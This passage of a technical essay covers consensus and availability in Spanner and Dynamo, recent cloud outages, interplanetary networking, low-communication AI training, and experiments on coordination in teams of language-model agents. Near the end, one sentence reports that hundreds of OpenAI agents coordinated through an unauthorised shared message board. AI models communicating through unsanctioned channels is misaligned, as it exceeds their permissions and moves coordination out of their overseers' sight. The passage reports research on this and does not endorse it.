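Only 7.6% of Spanner's incidents came from the network. User mistakes, such as overloading the database, caused 52.5%, and software bugs caused 13.3%. Individual data centres and whole regions sometimes lost contact with the rest, but the majority needed for decisions was never on the smaller side of the break. The two biggest outages came from bugs that affected every copy of a database at once.

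Brewer gave most of the credit to Google's private network rather than its clocks. At least three independent fibres typically connect each data centre to the others, so one cut cable doesn't isolate it. He acknowledged a bias in Spanner's favour, and his percentages count incidents without weighting them by the damage they did. Other networks may be less reliable. A study of several Microsoft data centres found an average of about 41 link failures a day, and spare equipment only partly made up for them.

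A failed leader still causes a short interruption. In one test, Corbett and colleagues put the leaders of 1,250 groups in one zone and then shut it down without warning. Reads almost stopped and took about ten seconds to recover fully, because the remaining sites had to wait for the leaders' leases to run out. A lease is a period, ten seconds by default, in which no other site may replace the leader. Shorter leases would speed up recovery but require more messages between sites to renew them.

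### Answering first and reconciling later

Amazon made the opposite choice for its shopping carts, because a customer who can't add an item may not buy it, while a slightly wrong cart does little harm. *Amazon's Dynamo* (DeCandia, Hastorun and colleagues, 2007) describes a database that accepts changes even when many of its nodes are unreachable.

Dynamo might keep three copies of each cart and count a change as complete once two nodes have stored it. A read also checks two nodes, so it normally finds at least one with the latest version. If one of the usual three nodes is down, another node stores its copy with a note of where it belongs and delivers it later. This keeps the cart working, but a read may then miss the latest version. During a partition, nodes on both sides can accept changes to the same cart.

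Dynamo detects the conflict with version vectors, as the halves of the mind on Earth and Mars do, and gives both versions to the shopping program to merge. The merged cart keeps everything the customer added, but deleted items can come back. Nodes find any other differences by comparing summaries of smaller and smaller sections of their data.

The nodes don't have to agree on which of them have failed. One node can treat another as failed while a third still exchanges messages with it. Early designs maintained a shared view of failures, but the engineers found it unnecessary.

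Dynamo's designers cared most about the slowest requests. A single page on Amazon's site typically drew on more than 150 services. If each of 150 services were slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, 78% of pages would wait for at least one slow service. If each were slow 0.1% of the time, 14% would. Amazon therefore set targets that 99.9% of requests had to meet, such as an answer within 300 milliseconds, instead of targets for the average request. The same calculation would apply to a thought that needed 150 parts of a mind.

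The cart service used this design to handle over 3 million checkouts in a single day. The design also influenced later databases such as Cassandra, according to lecture notes from the University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems*.

### What engineering changes and what it leaves

Google and Amazon reduced the cost of the theoretical limits in four main ways:

- **Private networks** make partitions rarer but don't rule them out.
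- **Good clocks** let distant sites put their changes in order without exchanging messages about the order. They don't help to copy the data.
- **Keeping data near its users** shortens most waits. Corbett and colleagues expected most applications to keep all their copies in one region, which is faster but gives less protection against a disaster there.
- **Limiting the operations that need a shared order** avoids most of the remaining delay. In F1, reads outnumbered changes by about 340 to 1. Of more than 100 million groups of records, typically one per customer, only about 6,000 were split into several pieces. Even so, about half of all changes involved more than one shard.

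None of these workarounds removes the delay for a change that must have a place in one worldwide order and survive the loss of any region. The leader can't confirm such a change until it has sent a copy to another region and received an acknowledgement. Between Tokyo and London, that round trip takes about 200 milliseconds, even with perfect clocks.

### How one mistake reaches every part

Close connections between sites also let mistakes spread. On 12 June 2025, a fault in a program called Service Control disrupted Google's cloud services worldwide. Service Control checks customers' requests against policies such as usage quotas. Google had installed a new version one region at a time to limit the damage from any bad code. But the faulty code didn't run during the installation, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it.

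That change arrived at about 10:45 in the morning, Pacific time, with some fields left blank by mistake. According to the company's report, quoted by Willison (2025), it reached Spanner tables around the world within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields in every region, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Spanner had worked correctly, giving every region the same policy. According to a copy of the report posted by Ventrata (2025), a switch for enabling the feature gradually would have exposed the fault in testing.

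Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty code within 40, Cyber Security News reported. Most regions recovered within two hours. The Iowa region took longer because its database was overloaded, according to thenote.app's *RESOLVED* (2025).

A timing error set off the AWS outage that began on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the system that maintains the northern Virginia internet addresses of DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases. One program writes numbered plans for these addresses, and three others apply the plans, working independently for safety.

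1. The first of the three checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The first finally applied its plan, which was now long out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second deleted that old plan, and all of the database's addresses in the region disappeared with it.

The first program's check was correct when it ran, but the plan was out of date by the time it took effect. In Paxos and Raft, the receiving sites prevent this kind of error by checking each request's number when it arrives and rejecting requests with old numbers. Here the deletion also left the system unable to apply new plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

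They restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but other services had depended on the database. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them. It tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. After they fixed it, a backlog of network updates caused health checks to fail on working machines, and automatic safeguards took those machines out of service.

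Copies of DynamoDB data in other regions kept serving requests, though they fell behind the copies in Virginia. They had caught up seven minutes after the addresses returned. Some services in other regions failed because they relied on Virginia, which their users may not have realised. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned. Its designers had prepared for the account system to stop responding (a crash fault), but it gave wrong responses instead (a Byzantine fault), which locked out legitimate users.

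A local failure can spread when other sites take over the work. Google Cloud (2026) reported that one of its three zones in London lost power in October 2026. The backup generators didn't start, because the main controller and its spare ran identical logic and both registered a disconnected cable as a working supply. Work then moved to the other two zones and overloaded them.

| Outage | Time to fix the original fault | Time until the main disruption ended |
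|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Google in London, October 2026 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 6 hours 8 minutes |

In each case, recovery took about five times as long as fixing the fault, because the parts had to reconnect and clear the backlog. One precaution is to practise for outages. In 2009, Google's engineers began deliberately interrupting Chubby, a coordination service that almost never failed, to find out what depended on it.

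### Networks between planets

These methods rely on round trips that take a fraction of a second. If every majority had to include a site on Mars, Spanner would lock a record for 6 to 44 minutes each time the record changed. A ten-second lease would run out before any renewal could arrive. With leases long enough to renew, a group that lost its leader might have to wait 44 minutes or more to choose another.

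Ordinary internet connections also work badly at this distance. TCP, the protocol behind much of the internet's traffic, exchanges messages before it sends any data. When Mars is 22 light-minutes away, the first data would arrive after 66 minutes instead of 22. TCP also needs a working path all the way to the destination, but a relay satellite may pass over a Mars rover only while it has no line of sight to Earth.

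In the late 1990s Vint Cerf, one of TCP's designers, and engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began work on an alternative that became delay-tolerant networking. It uses store-and-forward, in which the sender packs its data into self-contained bundles and each node along the way stores a bundle until the next link opens. The rover can pass its bundles to the satellite and carry on working. The satellite keeps them until Earth comes into view, and if one gets lost on the last stretch, the satellite resends it without involving the rover. Since orbits are predictable, the nodes can plan routes over links that don't exist yet.

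A satellite that sends a million bits per second and waits 44 minutes for each acknowledgement has to store about 2.6 billion unconfirmed bits. During a two-week break in contact, it would need room for all the data that arrived.

When replies take this long and links keep closing, a network can't depend on quick exchanges between its two ends, so intermediate nodes have to hold data until the next link opens. This store-and-forward method delivers the data but doesn't help the planets agree on anything. A mind spread across both planets could run something like Spanner within each planet and something like Dynamo between them.

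## How frontier training keeps one model consistent across thousands of chips

Most changes to a worldwide database affect only a few records, so its sites rarely have to wait for one another. Training a large AI model is harder to divide, because every step can change every number in the model.

A language model is a network of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pre-training, usually the longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token in samples of text. The chips work forward through the network's layers to make the predictions, then backward to find the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the errors. They change the weights slightly and move on to the next batch. Each of these steps starts from the weights the last one produced, so the steps have to run in order.

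### One training step

Frontier models are too large for one chip, so developers divide each training step among thousands of chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to do this, which large runs combine.

| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each copy of the model processes different text | The gradient for every weight, once per step |
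| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share the calculations in one layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Different chips hold different layers | The output of one group of layers, which the next group needs |
| Expert parallelism | Different chips hold different "experts", parts of a layer that each process only some of the tokens | Intermediate results for each token, on the way to its expert |

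Pipelines can leave chips idle. If eight groups of chips hold successive layers and a whole batch goes through at once, only one group works at a time, so each is idle for seven eighths of the step. Splitting the batch into 32 parts lets the groups work on different parts at the same time, which reduces the idle time to 18% of the step. Newer schedules can remove the rest by filling the gaps with calculations that no other group is waiting for.

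With data parallelism, the copies also have to stay identical. Suppose Tokyo and London each hold a full copy of the model. Tokyo calculates from its text that a certain weight should go up by 3 units, and London calculates from different text that it should go up by 1. An operation called an all-reduce adds up the numbers from all the copies and gives every copy the total. Both sites then raise the weight by the average, 2. They started with the same weights and made the same change, so they still match.

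With N copies, an all-reduce needs at least N − 1 messages to bring every copy's number together in one place. The other N − 1 copies then each need at least one more message to learn the total. That makes at least 2(N − 1) messages for each weight, or nearly two per copy.

The gradient of a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per number. When many copies train together, each has to receive about twice that, 4 terabytes, at every step and send as much. Over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second in each direction, this takes 320 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume about 20 tokens of text per weight and 4 million tokens per batch. On those assumptions, training takes 5 million steps, and the exchanges alone would take about 50 years.

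Inside a data centre, each copy of the model runs on many chips, and each chip has its own link. If a copy has 1,000 chips with links of 100 billion bits per second, the exchange takes a third of a second, and the chips can do some of it while they are still calculating. A mind split between Tokyo and London would need a connection carrying 100 trillion bits per second to exchange data as fast.

### When a chip fails

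In synchronous training, no copy of the model can start the next step until the all-reduce is complete, so one failed chip stops the whole run. The usual protection is to save checkpoints, which contain the weights and the other data needed to resume training. After a failure, the chips reload the last checkpoint and repeat any steps completed since then.

Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that unexpected failures interrupted training on about 16,000 chips 419 times in 54 days, or once every three hours. The chips still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. That failure rate is about one interruption per chip every six years. At the same rate per chip, a run on 1.2 million chips would be interrupted every two and a half minutes.

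A slow chip, or straggler, also holds up the others. If 9,999 chips finish a step in one second and the last takes 1.5 seconds, the whole step takes 1.5 seconds.

Some faulty chips produce wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions to it. This is a Byzantine fault, and the all-reduce spreads it. A wrong gradient from one chip goes into the total, and every copy makes the same bad change. The copies still match, so comparing their weights doesn't reveal the problem. Engineers can repeat a calculation on another chip to check it, or discard extreme values before averaging.

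### How large a training run can get

Even if chips never failed, a run that had to finish by a deadline would have a maximum size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated it for a three-month run with 2024 technology. They measured size in FLOP, arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a developer can train a larger model in the same time by adding chips in proportion. Beyond that, adding chips still helps, but the chips spend more and more of their time waiting for data. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, adding chips stops helping. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil worked, calls this point the "latency wall" in its summary, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

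The second limit follows from a few assumptions:

1. The model has 100 blocks of layers, and each block needs two matrix multiplications forward and two backward, one after another. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is long enough for about 2 billion of these steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can process about 9 quadrillion tokens.
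3. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough text for a model with 440 trillion weights.
4. Training this model takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

This is Amdahl's law applied to training, except that the serial part can shrink. In these formulas, doubling the batch size makes the largest possible run four times as large, because training on the same text takes fewer steps. But a larger batch only makes the gradient more accurate, and beyond a certain size the extra accuracy hardly helps. Nobody knows how fast that size grows as models improve. Under the most favourable assumption Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated, which they consider optimistic, a training run would have to reach 3 × 10³³ FLOP before chips started to wait.

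Longer runs help in the same way. Epoch AI found that frontier training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and suggested that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. By the same formulas, a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one.

These estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, and they leave out chip failures. Money and electricity may also limit training first. At September 2024 prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars. According to The Decoder, another Epoch AI analysis put the largest feasible run by 2030 at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with power and chip production as the main obstacles.

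Power is one reason to divide a training run between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though it predicts that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Google DeepMind has already trained a model, its first Gemini, across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear.

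### Many local steps, then one exchange

Distant sites can save a great deal of traffic by exchanging less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on different text for many steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each site works out how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these changes.
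3. Each site goes back to the weights it started with and applies the average change as if it were a gradient. It also adds momentum, a share of the average changes from earlier rounds. The copies now match again.

If the sites exchange every 100 steps, the 320-second exchange adds an average of 3.2 seconds per step, but all the traffic still comes in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them in turn while the chips keep training.

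Other groups have used the method over ordinary connections. Senghaas (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained by collaborators around the world. The newsletter Import AI (2025) covered a variant called DiLoCoX, whose developers report that it can pre-train a model with 107 billion weights on poorly connected clusters.

Exchanging updates less often can make the model worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that DiLoCo's results get worse as the number of sites or local steps between exchanges grows, if the amount of computation stays the same. But Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that a well-tuned DiLoCo improves more with model size than ordinary data-parallel training. A large model trained at a few sites may therefore lose little or nothing,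 while a small one trained at many sites may lose a lot.

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo still keep the sites in step, so a failure at one site can hold up all the others.

### Training without waiting

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this wait. It divides the chips into separate groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program called the syncer keeps a master copy. In the team's experiments, the weights formed 24 fragments, and the system exchanged one fragment per step:

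1. Each learner trains continuously and reports its progress to the syncer after every step.
2. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the experiments, the minimum was one. If there is time to spare, it waits slightly longer so that more learners can take part.
3. The syncer collects the fragment from those learners and combines their changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text.
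4. It updates the master copy and sends the new fragment to every learner. The learners replace their own versions without stopping.

The extra wait in step 2 proved important. In a test with eight learners running at different speeds, the model averaged 37.6 on image tasks when the syncer waited for all eight, but only 25.7 when it went ahead as soon as one was ready. Adding the short wait brought the score back to 37.0, and the learners still never had to stop.

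The team calls the minimum number of learners a quorum. Unlike quorums in Paxos, these don't have to overlap, because the syncer alone decides which version of each fragment is official, so two groups of learners can't create competing official versions. Training therefore depends on the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors separate from the AI chips. The team expects these processors to be much more stable than the chips.

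The Decoupled DiLoCo paper compares its design to the CAP theorem. Conventional training puts consistency first, since every chip has to work from the same weights. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the weights differ for a while so that training can continue through failures and slow connections. The comparison is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns exact answers to reads and writes.

### What happens when a learner fails

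Suppose learners in Tokyo, London and São Paulo are training together, and the London learner fails. The syncer gives London's changes a weight of zero, and the other two keep training. If London returns quickly, it resumes with slightly outdated model parameters, and the usual stream of fragments brings it up to date.

After a longer absence, London needs a fresh copy:

1. London reconnects to the syncer and receives the latest fragment. The fragment carries a vector clock, a set of counters that works like a version vector and shows how far each part of the system has got.
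2. London asks Tokyo for a complete copy of its weights and training records. Tokyo sends it after receiving a message from the syncer with the same vector clock.
3. While the copy is on its way, London stores any new fragments that arrive. It then applies them to the copy and rejoins.

London can't miss an update, because Tokyo's copy contains everything up to a known point and London has stored everything since. Tokyo and São Paulo keep training throughout.

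The system still needs checkpoints in case of a larger failure, and they have to be consistent with each other. If each part saved its state at a random moment, London's checkpoint might include an update from the syncer that the syncer's own checkpoint lacks. The team uses a method that Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985. The syncer saves its state and sends a marker to the learners, and each learner saves its own state when the marker arrives. The syncer also saves any messages that learners sent before receiving the marker but that arrived after the syncer had saved its state. The whole system can restart from these records together, and training doesn't have to stop while they are made.

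### How well it works

The table shows goodput, the share of the chips' time spent on useful training. The figures come from simulations in which each chip fails once a year on average. When a chip fails, "elastic" training pauses to reorganise, then continues without the group of chips that included the failed one.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
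| Conventional, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares 88% for decoupled training with 27% for training that is neither decoupled nor elastic. The fairer comparison is with the 58% for elastic training, which already exists. The simulated failure rate is also about six times the rate Meta reported. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. At the simulated chip counts on either side of 200,000, the results are 80% and 88% for elastic training, and 96% and 98% for eight learners. Decoupling would still help, but by about 12 percentage points instead of 30 or 61.

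The announcement also gives bandwidth figures of 0.84 billion bits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 billion for conventional training. These figures are also simulated, for a model with 5 billion weights trained across eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips that spend 95% of their time calculating. Part of the saving comes from compressing each number exchanged from 16 bits to 4. Without compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 billion bits per second, a sixtieth of the conventional figure.

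The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. A model with 5 billion weights had an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for its conventional counterpart. The largest model whose quality the team compared, with 9 billion weights, scored 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for its counterpart. Some individual results differed more. After further training, the 5-billion-weight model did worse than its counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much better on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

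The team trained its largest model, which had 12 billion weights, using eight learners in four regions of the United States. Douillard reports that the connections between regions carried 2 to 5 billion bits per second, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a conventional run across regions would have arranged for more bandwidth. The team reports this model's training speed but not its quality. Its physical experiments used around a thousand chips, not a million. It is not yet known whether the method works as well for a frontier model with hundreds of times as many weights.

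A signal can travel from Tokyo to London and back in 0.2 seconds, well within a one-second training step. A round trip between Earth and Mars at their farthest would take 2,640 steps. Learners in the experiments normally received each new fragment within about two steps, so the experiments provide little evidence that training could work at that distance.

### Why the copies don't have to match exactly

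Unlike two database sites with slightly different balances for the same account, two learners with slightly different weights usually don't have a problem, because gradient descent is a series of small corrections. Suppose the best value for a weight is 5, and its current values are 3.1 in Tokyo and 3.0 in London. Both learners compute that the weight should go up, so the average of their changes improves both copies. If the change is slightly too large or too small, later steps can correct it, because they measure the gradient again at the current weights. The gradient is only an estimate anyway, since each batch is a small sample of the text.

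Training therefore needs only approximate agreement, and several methods take advantage of this. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the sites partly mix their weights in each round, which keeps the differences between copies small but never makes them exactly equal. The results range from comparable to nearly the same as DiLoCo's. In *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), the machines exchange only the fastest-changing parts of the gradient. The resulting models reached a similar accuracy to models trained by exchanging the full gradient, in much less time.

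Approximation has limits. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, compressing each number to 4 bits increased the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but compressing it to 2 bits increased the error by 32%. The copies also can't drift too far apart. Suppose one part of Tokyo's network recognises cats and the next recognises dogs, while in London's network the two are swapped. Both networks work, but averaging their weights would produce two parts that each mix up cats and dogs. Starting from the same weights and synchronising often makes this less likely.

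Even learners that stay close together learn different things. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the changes from different learners pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancelled out when averaged. With 16 learners, the average change was about a quarter as long as each learner's own. The team corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately.

The system does keep exact records of some things, such as how many steps each learner has taken and which updates it has received. These records are tiny compared with the weights, so keeping them exact takes few resources. A spread-out mind could do the same, keeping approximate copies of what it has gradually learned and exact copies of the few facts its parts need to coordinate.

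### One set of weights isn't one running mind

After training, a company can copy the model's weights to thousands of machines. The copies stay identical without exchanging messages, as long as nobody changes them. Similarly, the two generals could have coordinated without messages by agreeing on a plan before leaving camp.

But what a running copy does also depends on its context, the text it has received and produced so far. Suppose copies in Tokyo and London have the same weights and the same context, and the Tokyo copy then receives a report that the probe is damaged. Their calculations now differ, and the Tokyo copy may cancel the probe's next manoeuvre while the London copy goes ahead with it. The copies can diverge even without any news, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. If the Tokyo copy writes "Jupiter" where the London copy writes "Saturn", each continues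 from its own choice.

Copies with identical weights have the same skills, habits, general knowledge and flaws, but not the same information about what is happening now. This is true even during training, when each copy reads different text. The all-reduce combines the weight changes that the copies compute from their text, but it doesn't share the text itself or the intermediate results. The other copies receive only slight adjustments to their weights, which may not be enough for them to recall a particular fact.

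Running copies can share new information with far less data by sending text instead of weights. A 1,000-word report takes up about 6,000 bytes, while a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, over 300 million times as much. But two copies that have read different reports may still make conflicting decisions. To agree on one plan, they need a consensus protocol or a leader, just as they would if their weights differed.

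## Teams of language-model agents as a test case

Developers now run copies of language models in teams of agents. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions such as editing files or searching the web. The agents can coordinate by writing to one another in ordinary language, without a consensus protocol, and several research groups have measured how well this works.

### Sharing out a programming job

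Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents three programming jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data and drawing a picture in code. Each job had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. The most parallel version had 18 independent subtasks, the mixed version had ten independent subtasks and a chain of ten, and the most serial version had 16 subtasks that depended on one another. Every agent in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

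In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. Amdahl's law limits five agents to speedups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 on the three versions of the task, from most parallel to most serial. The teams' speedups followed the same order, with large gains on the most parallel version and almost none on the most serial one. Even on the most parallel version, the teams overall fell significantly short of the limit, though the Claude teams alone did not.

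In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. The table compares the medians.

| Measure | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A team that organised itself was typically slower than one agent working alone. Sometimes two agents edited the same file at once and overwrote each other's work. Other agents replaced files that a teammate had finished, or started a function before the one it depended on existed. The agents also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything.

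Self-organised teams lost less time to slow agents, because faster ones could take over unfinished work. A simple program could keep that advantage and prevent most of the conflicts by keeping a single list of subtasks and giving each one to the next free agent, but only after the subtasks it depended on were complete. Mieczkowski and colleagues recommend studying scheduling methods from distributed computing, though they didn't test any.

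No scheduler can remove the dependencies. On the most serial version, teams with assigned subtasks used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

### When a team gets better answers

A team might also be more accurate than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which date from 2025. The latest version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

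- **Independent** agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised** teams have a lead agent that hands out the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised** teams debate among themselves.
- **Hybrid** teams have a lead agent, but the others can also message each other directly.

Every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less than the single agent did. The table shows how average success rates changed, from the worst kind of team to the best.

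| Task | Change compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news and regulations while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. Centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%.

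Each planning task was a short sequence of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The messages between them used up computation that the agents needed for the task.

Amdahl's law explains why a team can't speed up a chain of dependent steps, but not why the team would do worse than one agent. That loss came from splitting a fixed budget, and a team could avoid it by giving the whole chain to one member.

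Kim and colleagues' finding with the strongest statistical support was that teams help less when a single agent already does well. The gains tended to disappear once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. Better models will pass that mark on more tasks, so a team that helps on a task today may not help on it next year.

Larger teams also used more of their budget on coordination. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from teams of up to four agents that a team of ten would need about 157 turns of reasoning and reply for a task that takes one agent seven turns. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more, a pattern similar to the peak in Gunther's formula.

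*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of an earlier version of the study, reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. According to the latest version, these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens the agents produced. When measured by failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The larger figures also didn't help to predict success once the analysis included other measures of coordination. Having one agent check the others' work seems to help, but by much less than the larger figures suggest.

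### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents a much simpler task. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the whole group had to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sent the others a proposal and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Every message arrived on time.

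With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Most of the failures were what consensus theory calls liveness failures, in which the agents ran out of time, rather than safety failures, in which they agreed on a wrong value.

These failures reveal little about the limits of coordination, because consensus is easy when no component fails. The agents could have announced their starting numbers and all adopted the lowest.

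The results also depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present, when none were, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones reduced agreement further, again mostly by causing stalls.

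Anand and Pappas tried to fix the problem by using the trimming filter described earlier, which discards the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. They connected 15 honest agents to one another and added various numbers of faulty ones. The agents ran for a fixed number of rounds, so they didn't have to decide when to stop. Any shared number counted as agreement.

Without the filter, agreement often failed even when the group was large enough under the 3f + 1 rule. That rule guarantees only that a suitable method exists, and a language model may not find or follow it. With the filter, the agents agreed in about 100% of runs. In one set of ten runs with two faulty agents, the filter raised the agreement rate from 10% to 100%. Giving unfiltered agents more rounds didn't reliably help.

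Even when every agent was honest, a filter set to handle six faulty agents raised agreement from 60% to 100%. Discarding the six highest and six lowest numbers leaves only a few in the middle, so the agents have much less to disagree about.

This is good evidence that a simple rule can fix a coordination failure, but it comes from a small study. The agents ran Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and each setting had only 10 to 30 runs. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. Anand and Pappas also gave the filter an easy test, because their faulty agents pushed towards the extremes and had no information about the filter. On a network where not every agent could reach every other, the unfiltered agents already agreed most of the time, and the filter added little.

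### How a stronger model did

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a harder game. The 36 agents were in a network where each could see only its neighbours' choices, and they had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. If they all agreed, half would earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half the reverse. Otherwise, none would earn anything.

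GPT-5.6 Sol's agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models, with 3 billion to over 100 billion parameters, agreed in only 2 of 1,080 games under the same conditions. The shape of the network still mattered a great deal for GPT-5.6 Sol, as the table shows.

| Network | Agreed, with messages between neighbours | Agreed, without messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents have many connections | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
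| Clusters with many shortcuts between them | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Nine tight groups of four, with few links between groups | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's agents usually followed the majority of their neighbours. In the third network, a group of four could settle on red while the next group settled on blue. Most agents then saw a majority for their own colour, so they had no reason to switch. Messages helped because the agents used them to describe parts of the network their neighbours couldn't see.

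Even the result of 0 out of 30 doesn't show a limit on coordination. If the agents had agreed beforehand to switch to red whenever a neighbour was red, and never to switch back, a single agent starting with red would have been enough to turn all 36 red within 35 rounds, without any messages. Agents that preferred blue would have earned £0.15 instead of nothing. The delay is harder to avoid, because information can cross only one link per round.

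Messages that reached the whole network also helped some of the weaker models. On the first kind of network, agents running the smallest open model reached agreement in all 30 games when every agent could read every message, and in none when messages reached only neighbours. Outside such games, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board.

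### A thousand agents making the same choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) that much larger groups can agree without being told to. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it all the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

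Most of the models tended to follow the majority. De Marzo and colleagues describe this with one number, the majority force β. If m is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing B, the probability that the next agent chooses A is approximately:

P = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

Suppose 60% of the agents choose A, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses A about 60% of the time, and the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3, it chooses A 77% of the time, and the majority grows quickly.

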